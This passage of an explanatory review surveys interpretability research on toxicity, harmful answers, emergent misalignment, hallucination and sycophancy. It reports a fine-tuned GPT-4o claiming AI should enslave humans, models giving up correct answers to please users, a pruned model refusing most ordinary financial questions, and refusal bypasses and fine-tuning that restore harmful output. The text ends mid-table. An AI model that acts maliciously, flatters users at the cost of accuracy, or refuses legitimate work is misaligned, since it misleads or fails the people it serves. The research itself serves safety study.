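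The "circuit breakers" in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) are a fine-tuning method, despite their name. The method trains a model so that its internal states on harmful text no longer resemble the original ones.

### How preference training suppresses toxicity

Developers more often reduce toxicity by training a model on people's preferences between possible answers. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined what one such method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), changes inside GPT-2 Medium. Each training example has a prompt, a preferred continuation and a rejected one. DPO minimises

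−log σ(β log[P(preferred) / P₀(preferred)] − β log[P(rejected) / P₀(rejected)])

where P is the probability under the model in training, P₀ is the probability under the original model, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model lowers this loss by making preferred continuations more likely than they were originally, and rejected ones less likely.

Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 Medium on about 6,000 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences, and its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Li and colleagues' experiment had the same starting score by coincidence, since it used a different model, different prompts and a different classifier.

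To see how this happened, they trained a probe to recognise toxic comments from the original model's internal states. They then searched for MLP neurons whose value vectors (what each neuron adds to the residual stream) point in nearly the same direction as the probe. Many of these vectors promoted swear words or insults. Subtracting one of them from the model's state in the last layer lowered toxicity to 0.305.

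DPO left these vectors almost unchanged. It made very small changes to all the model's weights, which together shifted the residual stream away from the directions that activate the toxic neurons. Much of the shift came from neurons in earlier layers that are normally inactive. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation instead of zero, so it adds a small amount of its value vector in reverse. DPO moved many of the inactive neurons' value vectors slightly in the direction opposite to the shift, and the negative activations reversed these changes so that they added to the shift. Because the shift was spread over so many neurons, it barely disturbed the rest of the model's behaviour.

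Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the ability to produce toxic text rather than removing it. To confirm this, they multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons, which determine when the neurons activate, by ten. Toxicity returned to 0.458, and the model still predicted ordinary text as well as it had after DPO.

### How much do the toxic neurons explain?

This reversal shows that the toxic neurons can still produce toxic text, but not that DPO works mainly by reducing their activation. Multiplying a key by ten can activate a neuron far more strongly than the original model did. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation more directly in four models. In each original model, they set the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their average activations after DPO and left the others alone. If DPO does work mainly this way,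 the change should reproduce most of its effect.

| Toxicity score | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 toxic neurons set to their values after DPO | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| All neurons that DPO shifted away from toxicity | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

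The toxic neurons accounted for 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. To match DPO, Yang and colleagues had to change more than half of all MLP neurons, or about 239,000 in Llama. These included neurons that promote toxic words, which became less active, and neurons that oppose toxic words, which became more active. DPO shifted the remaining neurons slightly towards toxicity. The patches left those neurons unchanged, which probably explains why the patched models were less toxic than the DPO models in two of the four cases.

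Yang and colleagues describe the harmful abilities as "merely thinly masked" and suggest that a small disruption almost anywhere in the model could bring them back. Their account depends on treating toxicity as a single direction in the model's internal space. When they used three directions in GPT-2 Medium, many neurons counted as toxic along one direction and anti-toxic along another, so they could no longer sort the neurons into consistent groups.

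Switching the toxic neurons off completely doesn't do much either. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) removed the 500 most toxic value vectors, and toxicity fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3 0.6B. They attribute the small drop to the remaining neurons. A value vector that opposes toxic words promotes them when its neuron has a negative activation, so combinations of apparently harmless neurons can still produce toxic output.

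This doesn't necessarily contradict the success of Li and colleagues' 12 cuts, because an edge in their graph can carry the output of an entire MLP layer, which has 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 Small. Cutting 12 such edges can interrupt far more of the computation than cutting 12 connections between individual neurons. The two experiments also used different models and prompts, so they don't show which approach works better.

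Duan and colleagues got better results by removing a set of toxic directions from the output weights of MLP layers throughout much of the network. In Qwen3 8B, this lowered toxicity from 0.452 to 0.253. Removing the same number of random directions had no such effect. Removing the toxic directions also raised perplexity, another measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 10.60 to 11.38. A method that has the model examine its own answers reduced toxicity slightly more, to 0.243, with almost no change in perplexity. So even a successful intervention on a model's internals may be no better than a method that doesn't use them.

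The best place to intervene also varies between models. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) reports that subtracting a toxic direction from the input to attention worked best in GPT-2 but had almost no effect in an 8-billion-parameter model, where the output of the MLP layers was the best target. In Mistral, *Head Pursuit* (2025) reduced toxic completions by reversing the outputs of 8 to 32 selected attention heads, whereas reversing random heads left toxicity unchanged or increased it. A small set of components can therefore affect toxicity specifically in a larger model too, but the developer has to find that set again for each model. Safety training may make the search easier. By pruning weights, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) finds that this training makes the parameters behind harmful answers more separable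 from those behind harmless abilities.

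## Do harmful answers depend on a small set of weights?

A weight is a single number in one of a model's matrices, a much smaller unit than the connections that Li and colleagues cut in GPT-2 Small. Modern models have billions of weights. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues searched for the ones a model needs to produce harmful answers. When they set at most one weight in about 100,000 to zero, chat models became much worse at answering harmful requests and lost little of their other abilities. But brief retraining largely restored the harmful answers, so removing these weights doesn't erase what the model knows.

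### Scoring each weight

The method begins with 412 harmful requests, each with an answer that the model itself wrote in a condition that bypassed its refusals. For each pair, the loss is

L = −log P(answer | request)

Each weight w then gets a score, averaged over all the pairs:

score = w × ∂L/∂w

Setting w to zero changes it by −w. If the gradient ∂L/∂w (the rate at which the loss changes with w) stayed constant, the loss would therefore change by −w × ∂L/∂w, which is the score with its sign reversed. This is only an estimate, but it takes just one forward and one backward pass per pair to compute for every weight, whereas testing billions of weights one by one would be impractical.

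The sign matters because a weight can work for or against a harmful answer. Suppose two weights both equal 0.5 and their gradients are −0.2 and +0.2, so their scores are −0.1 and +0.1. Removing the first should raise the loss by 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely, while removing the second should do the opposite. If the researchers ignored the sign, the two weights would look equally good to prune.

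Many weights that support harmful answers also support ordinary ones. Orgad and colleagues therefore calculate a second score for each weight, using 412 harmless instructions and their answers. Unlike the first score, this one ignores the sign, because a large effect in either direction suggests that the weight matters for harmless answers. They prune the weights that rank highest for harmful answers, except those that also rank high for harmless ones.

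The final set contains 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or about 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first ranking selected 0.004% of the weights, so the second apparently excluded at least three quarters of them. Most of the weights that are most important for harmful answers therefore seem to matter for ordinary text too, and the method prunes only the rest.

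### How much pruning reduces harmful answers

Chat models usually refuse harmful requests, and pruning can make them refuse more. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), a different pruning method raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 55.7% to 93.2%. To test whether a model has also become less able to answer, researchers need to bypass its refusals. Orgad and colleagues did this in several ways and used an automatic classifier to score the answers from 0 to 1. To score highly, an answer must contain specific, relevant information, not just an agreement to help.

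The researchers tested the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 2.5 32B. The strictest condition also prevented the models from refusing. Before pruning, the models scored 0.64 to 0.79 on different requests from the dataset used to find the weights. Pruning lowered these scores by 82% to 95% and reduced accuracy on trivia questions by no more than 5 percentage points.

Pruning had a weaker effect on a separate set of requests. In the same condition, Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 (14B) and 0.46 (32B). The effect is large, but it varies with the model and the requests, and the pruned 32B model still gives many harmful answers.

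When pruned models could not refuse, they often produced incoherent or repetitive text. Llama's answers to trivia questions were as coherent as before, which suggests that the pruning had not damaged the model in general. However, its average accuracy on a group of reasoning tests fell from 63% to 58%. Across all the benchmarks, scores fell most on instruction following.

Orgad and colleagues also pruned random weights of about the same size, taking the same number from each matrix. This changed neither the harmful answers nor the models' other abilities. It's a weak test, because most individual weights in a large model hardly matter. In a stricter test, they kept the top-ranked weights and pruned the same number ranked just below them. This also reduced harmful answers, but by less than pruning the top-ranked weights did, especially in the Qwen models. The ranking identifies the more important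 weights, but there is no sharp boundary between them and the rest.

The weights are also spread across many layers. The researchers tried pruning only those in a continuous block of layers. In Llama, a block of 16 of the 32 layers was enough to reproduce the full effect, but none of the eight-layer blocks they tried within it came close. In the Qwen models, half the layers were not enough.

The same weights seem to contribute to several kinds of harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues pruned weights selected using one kind of harmful request, such as requests for malware, and tested the model on another kind, such as requests for hate speech. They excluded requests that belonged to both kinds. Harmful answers decreased substantially for almost every pair. The weights selected for different kinds of harm also overlapped far more with one another than with weights selected for trivia questions.

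### Producing harmful answers and recognising them

A content moderation system has to recognise harmful text but does not need to write it. To test whether pruning separates these abilities, Orgad and colleagues asked models to judge whether a request was harmful and to explain why.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Qwen 2.5 14B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0–1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
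| Quality of explanations (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests judged harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests judged harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |

These results come from a less strict condition than the one above. The pruned models refused nearly all requests for an explanation, so the researchers had to bypass refusals for the explanations and judgements too.

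The models lost much more of their ability to produce harmful answers than of their ability to discuss them. Orgad and colleagues describe the other abilities as largely preserved. That is a fair description for harmful requests, but the pruned Llama misjudged almost a third of the harmless ones.

They then used the same method to look for the weights behind each ability. These sets barely overlapped, which supports the idea that the abilities are separate. However, they could not remove Llama's ability to detect harm without also damaging its factual accuracy and coherence, so this ability does not seem to have its own small set of weights.

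### Factual knowledge is harder to separate

Orgad and colleagues ran a control to check whether their method could isolate any ability, in which case its success with harmful answers would reveal little about how models organise them. They selected weights that support correct answers to 1,000 trivia questions and pruned them. In all three models, factual accuracy fell, but harmful answers declined roughly in proportion. Pruning for harmfulness, by contrast, had steeply reduced harmful answers before trivia accuracy fell much.

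The contrast suggests that separability depends on the behaviour and not just on the method. It also fits evidence that a fact can have several working paths through a model. But the comparison is uneven. The harmfulness classifier gives higher scores to answers with specific information, so a model that recalls fewer facts should score lower even if factual recall and harmful answers use different weights. The control also targets factual recall in general, so a single fact or a narrow subject might still be separable.

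*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) applied the same method to sycophancy. It found that pruning 1,000 weights made models defer less to users' false beliefs but also made them less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources.

### Separability increases during training

Pruning reduced harmful answers less in pretrained models, which have not yet had chat or safety training. When trivia accuracy was allowed to fall by no more than 5 points, pruning reduced harmful answers by 92% in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B but by only 48% in the pretrained version.

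OLMo 3 7B's developers released a checkpoint from each stage of training, so we can see when the difference appears. The table gives the largest reduction in harmful answers achieved without lowering trivia accuracy by more than 5 points. Orgad and colleagues ran the stricter test only on the chat versions.

| OLMo 3 7B after | Reduction, refusal still possible | Reduction, refusal prevented |
|---|---|---|
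| Initial pretraining | 37.1% | – |
| Further pretraining | 46.4% | – |
| Training on long texts | 70.4% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning mainly made the model more likely to refuse, so much of the effect disappeared when refusal was impossible. From the DPO stage onwards, pruning also impaired the harmful answers themselves. Mistral 7B, which was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, showed a reduction of only 12.2% in the stricter test.

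Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training concentrates the weights critical to harmful answers into a smaller, more separable set. They call this mechanistic compression. The results across training checkpoints fit this account but can't establish that safety training is the cause, because each stage also adds other kinds of training. Model size also matters. Harmful answers were not separable in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and were separable in a 7-billion-parameter one only with significant damage to its other abilities.

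This is compatible with the finding that DPO lowers toxicity through tiny changes across most of a model, because a change spread across many weights can still alter which of them a behaviour depends on most. The experiments also study different behaviours, continuing a toxic sentence and answering a harmful request.

### Over-refusal and relearning

General benchmarks can miss damage to a model's answers on harmless subjects that resemble harmful ones. Orgad and colleagues tested this with ordinary questions about financial advice, where models learn to refuse some requests. Llama refused 2.3% of these questions before pruning and 70.1% afterwards. The Qwen models rarely refused, but often apologised before they answered.

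The pruned weights are necessary for much of the harmful behaviour, but they are not a complete circuit for it either. When the researchers kept only these weights and set all the others to zero, the model stopped working. A harmful answer still needs grammar, general knowledge and everything else an ordinary answer needs.

Brief fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the pruned models' harmful answers. A language model acting as judge rated these answers as less useful on average than those from unpruned models given the same fine-tuning. Some had the format of a harmful answer but little usable content. The quick recovery still suggests that much of the underlying knowledge remained after pruning, as it has after many attempts at unlearning.

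Training on harmless instructions can also weaken a chat model's safeguards. After such training, the pruned Llama's harmfulness score was 88% lower than the unpruned model's, but for Qwen 32B it was only 32% lower. Pruning methods like this one can weaken safeguards too, because, according to *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), safety training often depends on a small share of a model's neurons.

### When narrow training spreads

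A model can also behave badly when nobody asks it to. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful or malicious answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes asserting that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 after the same fine-tuning.

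This effect, known as emergent misalignment, is more than a loss of refusals. The fine-tuned models usually still refused harmful requests, and models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a pretrained model, so it does not depend on earlier safety training.

Orgad and colleagues tested whether pruning could prevent the spread. They used three kinds of bad advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports, and followed the same steps for each:

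1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 5,000 examples of bad advice.
2. Have this copy answer 1,000 other questions on the same subject.
3. Use those answers to select weights, and prune the weights from the original model.
4. Fine-tune the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples.

The pruned models learned to give bad advice on the chosen subject about as well as unpruned ones did, but for every model and kind of advice, they gave fewer misaligned answers on other subjects. Pruning random weights had no such effect. Pruning weights selected with one kind of bad advice usually also reduced the spread of misalignment from training on another. Presumably the pruned models learned the bad advice through other weights, in a way that affected their general behaviour less. Pruning sometimes had side effects, such as a significant drop in Qwen 14B's coding ability when the weights were selected with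 the extreme sports examples.

Pruning the weights for harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less, so the two problems seem to depend on largely different weights. An earlier abstract of this work, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism*, suggested that the concentration of harmful-answer weights explains emergent misalignment, but the later experiments don't support such a close link.

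Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, also found shared components, in this case attention heads. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen 2.5 3B on the same three kinds of advice and ranked each copy's heads by how far they moved the model's internal state in a direction associated with misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model.

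| Misaligned answers (%) | Medical advice | Financial advice | Extreme sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 38.9 | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9 | 12.5 | 11.1 |
| Five random heads replaced, average of ten sets | 33.5 | 55.3 | 42.6 |

The random heads came from the same layers, which makes them a fairly demanding control. But the test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each, and one fine-tuned model per subject. Like causal tracing, it doesn't identify which weights are responsible. More than half of the medical model's misaligned answers remained, which suggests that other components contribute too.

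### Persona features

None of this explains why training on bad medical advice makes a model malicious on other subjects. To find out, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) examined GPT-4o's internal states in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the states of a middle layer into 2.1 million features, then compared each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. From the 1,000 features whose activity rose most, they selected the ten that most strongly affected misalignment when added to the model's states.

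The strongest of these, the "toxic persona" feature, responds to text such as quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm.

The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious ones. Bad medical advice is easier to predict if its author is such a character, so fine-tuning on it strengthens the features for that character, and the model also picks up other behaviour associated with it. This could also explain why pruning for one kind of bad advice reduces the spread of bad behaviour from fine-tuning on another.

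These features may give early warning of misalignment. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the models still showed no misalignment in the researchers' tests. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data was bad. However, different features produced different kinds of bad behaviour, and no single feature matched the full behaviour of any fine-tuned model. The researchers also knew in advance which behaviour to look for, which would often not be the case in practice.

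*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) likewise found that a small fraction of features accounted for most of the change in activity in open models. Most of the features that changed related to things like prompt structure, but a few categories, including sarcasm, manipulation and role play, grew stronger in every model.

Reversing emergent misalignment may not require any knowledge of a model's internals. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and the rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice lowered the rate to 0.5%, so it mostly stopped the bad behaviour from spreading beyond code, but that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

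Stopping training early might avoid the problem, but the evidence conflicts. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied 12 open models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters and found that misalignment appears late, after a model has nearly finished learning the narrow task. But in a Qwen coding model, Betley and colleagues found that misalignment and skill at the task developed too closely together for early stopping to be a simple solution.

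Emergent misalignment may also depend on incidental properties of the training data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in *An Emergent Mirage*, but the rapid recovery they saw after retraining on good examples largely disappeared when they controlled for answer length. Internal changes that earlier work had linked to misalignment did not consistently occur with it. It is still unclear whether the weights that Orgad and colleagues pruned, the heads that Haseeb and Tahir replaced and the persona features in GPT-4o belong to the same mechanism, because the experiments used different models and measured different kinds of components.

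## Do hallucination and sycophancy come from a few neurons or attention heads?

A language model hallucinates when it makes a plausible but false statement, and is sycophantic when it agrees with a user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers have linked both behaviours to small sets of neurons or attention heads, but the kinds of evidence differ. A neuron's activity can predict a hallucination without helping to cause it. Even a neuron that helps to cause hallucinations may be one of thousands that do.

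### Neurons that predict hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that are unusually active when a model gives a false answer. They studied six Gemma, Llama and Mistral models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. They had each model answer trivia questions ten times, then kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without admitting ignorance. GPT-4o marked the words that contained the answer. For every MLP neuron, they then measured

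contribution = ‖hⱼ‖ / ‖h‖

where hⱼ is the vector that neuron j adds, h is the output of its whole layer, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. They averaged these contributions over the words of the answer and trained a classifier on them:

P(hallucination) = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …)

Here xⱼ is the neuron's average contribution and θⱼ is the weight the classifier gives it. The training data also included the words around each answer, labelled as not hallucinated, so that the classifier would ignore neurons that are active regardless of the text.

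Training minimised the classifier's errors plus an L1 penalty, λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …), which sets most of the weights to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues call the neurons left with positive weights H-Neurons. Depending on the model, they made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons. The researchers chose λ for the best combination of classifier accuracy and performance on trivia with the selected neurons suppressed, so the procedure favours neurons whose suppression does little harm to trivia performance.

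They compared the H-Neurons with the same number of random neurons, using a new classifier for each set. The table shows three of the six models.

| Accuracy at detecting hallucinations (%) | General trivia | Biomedical questions | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, H-Neurons | 76.9 | 71.0 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B, random neurons | 62.0 | 56.0 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, H-Neurons | 70.1 | 66.0 | 43.1 |
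| Llama 3.1 8B, random neurons | 56.1 | 52.9 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, H-Neurons | 82.7 | 74.3 | 96.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, random neurons | 68.4 | 66.9 | 69.6 |

The H-Neurons did better than the random neurons in 23 of 24 comparisons across all the models and four sets of questions. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on questions about things that don't exist. But the random neurons often did better than guessing too, so signs of hallucination must be spread widely through these models.

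The classifiers had been trained only on general trivia, so Gao and colleagues take the classifiers' success on biomedical questions as evidence of a general pattern. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested a wider range of subjects, including law, finance, moral reasoning and security flaws in code. It scored classifiers by the probability of ranking a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across five models, the average score fell from 0.783 on the subject a classifier was trained on to 0.563 on a different subject. A detector would therefore need new training for each subject.

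### What scaling the neurons changes

To test whether the H-Neurons influence behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3 while the models answered. They had a particular hypothesis in mind. A model that invents an answer to an impossible question is still supplying what the user asked for, so the neurons might support a general tendency to go along with requests, even at the expense of truth or safety. Gao and colleagues call this over-compliance, and they tested for it in four ways:

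- a question with a false premise, such as one about cats' feathers
- a passage of false information, followed by questions about it
- a challenge to a correct answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?")
- a harmful request in a prompt designed to bypass refusals

Amplifying the neurons generally increased compliance on all four tests, and suppressing them reduced it. In Gemma 3 4B, however, sycophancy rose and then fell as the scaling factor increased. The average slope was 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the larger ones, presumably in percentage points of compliance per unit of the scaling factor. If so, even tripling the neurons' activity changed compliance by only about five or six points.

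The experiment supports a causal role for the H-Neurons, which the classifier alone could not establish. But over-compliance is only one interpretation of the results. In the second test, a model counts as over-compliant if it answers from the passage in its prompt, which is often what a user wants. Neurons that make the model rely more on its prompt in general might produce similar results.

The same neurons predicted hallucination in the pretrained versions of the models, and chat training changed them less than it changed most neurons. Gao and colleagues suggest that the tendency to hallucinate begins in pretraining, which rewards a fluent continuation whether or not it is true. They don't recommend just switching the neurons off, because suppression alone did not control hallucination well enough while keeping the models useful.

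### Why a sparse classifier makes arbitrary choices

The L1 penalty produces a short list of neurons, but it can do so even when many others carry the same information. Suppose two neurons always make identical contributions, so x₁ = x₂. The classifier's prediction then depends only on the sum θ₁ + θ₂. If the best sum is 1, the penalties for three ways of dividing it are:

| Weights (θ₁, θ₂) | L1 penalty, \|θ₁\| + \|θ₂\| | Squared penalty, θ₁² + θ₂² |
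|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

If two neurons are identical, the L1 penalty is the same whichever one gets the weight, so the training objective doesn't determine which one does. Real neurons are rarely identical, but when two are similar, the one that predicts slightly better in the training sample may get all the weight, and another sample might favour the other. A squared (L2) penalty divides the weight between them. A neuron with zero weight under L1 may therefore be closely associated with hallucination but redundant for the classifier.

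Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, checked whether this happens with H-Neurons in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. Each has 348,160 MLP neurons. Detection still worked well, with classifiers that used two to nine neurons scoring from 0.61 to 0.97 on the measure that Vaddi and Vaddi used. But further tests on Gemma 3 4B gave little reason to think that these neurons were special.

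| Gemma 3 4B | General trivia | Biomedical questions | Web search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons selected | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Selected neurons with a close correlate outside the selection | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Overlap between selections from resampled data | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons that also rank highest under L2 | 10% | 25% | 0% |

In total, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation stronger than 0.7, positive or negative, with at least one neuron the classifier had left out. For the third row, Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on five random resamples of the training data. The overlap is the number of neurons that two selections share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two sets of ten with an overlap of 0.47 would share six or seven neurons.

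No neuron was selected for all three kinds of question. General trivia and biomedical questions shared four, far more than chance would produce among 348,160 neurons, but biomedical and web search questions shared none. But a classifier trained on one kind of question always did better than guessing on the others, with scores from 0.63 to 0.87. This suggests a common signal that many different sets of neurons can detect. All three datasets ask for facts, which may be why these classifiers transferred better than Vaddi and Vaddi's did.

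If two neurons' activations are closely correlated, one can replace the other in the classifier but may not do so in the model. Neurons that are active at the same time may add quite different vectors to the residual stream, so suppressing one might have an effect that suppressing the other would not. Settling this would require suppressing the correlated neurons as well, which Cavus and colleagues leave for future work.

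Cavus and colleagues suppressed the selected neurons and, for comparison, the same number of random neurons from the same layers. On general trivia, Gemma's accuracy fell from 0.496 to 0.472 with the H-Neurons suppressed and to 0.482 with random ones suppressed. They consider this a confirmed causal effect because the fall to 0.472 was statistically significant, but their test compared the suppressed model with the intact one. Suppressing random neurons produced more than half of that drop, which leaves about one percentage point for the H-Neurons. On biomedical questions, suppressing MedGemma's H-Neurons lowered its accuracy from 0.486 to 0.477, while suppressing random neurons raised it to 0.504.

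Suppressing hallucination neurons made the models less accurate, possibly because the researchers' scoring rules treat a refusal as a wrong answer. Under these rules, a model that guessed less often would lose accuracy even if it made fewer false statements. The researchers also selected every neuron with a non-zero weight, whereas Gao and colleagues selected only those with positive weights. Some of the neurons they suppressed may therefore have been more active during correct answers.

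### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

Finding neurons that predict hallucination doesn't explain why a model guesses. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to find directions in a model's internal states that indicate whether it recognises an entity, such as a person or film. Altering the states along these directions changed whether a chat model refused to answer, even though the autoencoders were trained on the pretrained version of that model. It also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry facts about the entity to the end of the prompt, a late step in factual recall.

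Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, features that represent being unable to answer are active by default. If the question is which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for familiar entities suppress the default features, and the model answers "basketball". The invented name "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate the familiar-entity features, so the default features stay active and the model answers that it can't find a record of such a person.

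The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. When they activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, or inhibited the features for unfamiliar names or for being unable to answer, the model answered that he plays chess. According to Anthropic, the model can make similar errors without intervention when it has learned a name but little else about the person. For example, it credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a well-known paper that he did not write. The familiar-entity features were weakly active in that case, and inhibiting them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

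Changing specific steps in these experiments produced the expected answers, so they support a more detailed causal account than the work on H-Neurons does. The account is still incomplete. The researchers often had to change features by much more than their normal activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse to name Michael Jordan's sport. The evidence also comes from only a few prompts in one model.

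The mechanism also doesn't offer a simple way to remove hallucinations. Inhibiting the "known answer" features for Michael Jordan sometimes made the model uncertain about a fact it knew. To stop only the false answers, an engineer would have to make the features respond to whether the model knows the particular fact, not just whether the name is familiar.

The H-Neurons could be part of this mechanism, since both seem to favour answering over admitting ignorance. However, the two were found in different models with different methods, and a neuron that predicts hallucination could just as well respond to the decision to guess as help cause it.

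### Tuning the heads behind an apology

Research on sycophancy has focused more on attention heads, partly because a head can carry information from a user's objection to the model's reply. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied how models react when a user answers them with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama 2 13B Chat wrongly admitted a mistake almost every time and abandoned 81% of its correct answers.

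To find the heads involved, they used path patching. They ran the model on an objection and on a matched prompt in which the user agrees ("I do think that is true, are you sure?"). They then replaced one head's output in the first run with its output from the second, and measured the change in the score of "Apologies" relative to "Yes". About 4% of the heads had a noticeable effect, and the strongest one lowered the measure by 5.1%. These heads attended about three times as much to the user's challenge as the other heads.

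When the researchers replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked heads with averages, the rate of apologies fell from 100% to 18%. Accuracy after a challenge rose from 30% to either 40% or 44% (the paper gives both figures). Accuracy could rise only as far as the model's existing knowledge allowed. The researchers had also used path patching to select heads for their effect on the word "Apologies", and a model can apologise and still repeat its correct answer, or change its answer without apologising.

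The heads with the largest patching effects are not always the best ones to remove. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) explains that a head that carries the user's opinion may have other functions, and zeroing its output removes those too. The paper therefore ranks heads for ablation by how much removing each one reduces sycophancy while preserving accuracy.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the attention heads they had identified instead of removing them, and left the rest of the model unchanged. They call this method pinpoint tuning. The training examples taught the model to defend correct answers and revise wrong ones.

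| Llama 2 13B Chat | Correct answers kept after a challenge (%) | Challenges answered without an apology (%) | Accuracy on maths problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.9 | 0.1 | 33.9 |
| All weights fine-tuned | 84.1 | 61.6 | 25.3 |
| LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices | 79.7 | 70.0 | 37.9 |
| 64 selected heads fine-tuned | 86.7 | 71.9 | 35.5 |
| 64 random heads fine-tuned, average of five sets | 74.1 | 60.1 | – |

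Pinpoint tuning worked slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning and avoided the damage that ordinary fine-tuning did to the model's mathematical ability. But tuning random heads produced 81% as much improvement in keeping correct answers, so the model could evidently learn to stand by its answers through many other heads. As with editing facts, changing a behaviour by tuning certain heads is little evidence that the behaviour originally depended on them. LoRA didn't target the selected heads and also preserved mathematical ability, so most of pinpoint tuning's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning may come from changing less of the model.

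The improvement barely carried over to another form of sycophancy. On survey questions about philosophy, politics and language research, the model chose the answer that matched the user's stated views 83.5% of the time before pinpoint tuning and 81.3% after.

### Easy to detect, harder to steer

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) directly compared how well parts of a model predict sycophancy with how much they influence it. They trained probes to distinguish cases where a model gave up a correct answer from cases where it kept one. In Gemma 3 4B, probes reached 99.6% accuracy on the residual stream and 97.3% on the MLP outputs. Accuracy was already high in the early layers, so the probes may have relied partly on simple differences in wording. Only a small group of attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, gave high accuracy.

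Each probe's weights define a direction, w. To steer the model, Genadi and colleagues added a multiple of this direction to the state h:

steered state = h + α × s × w / ‖w‖

where s sets the scale and α sets the strength. A negative α should make the model less sycophantic. They measured the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after a challenge.

| Correct answers abandoned (%) | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
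|---|---|---|
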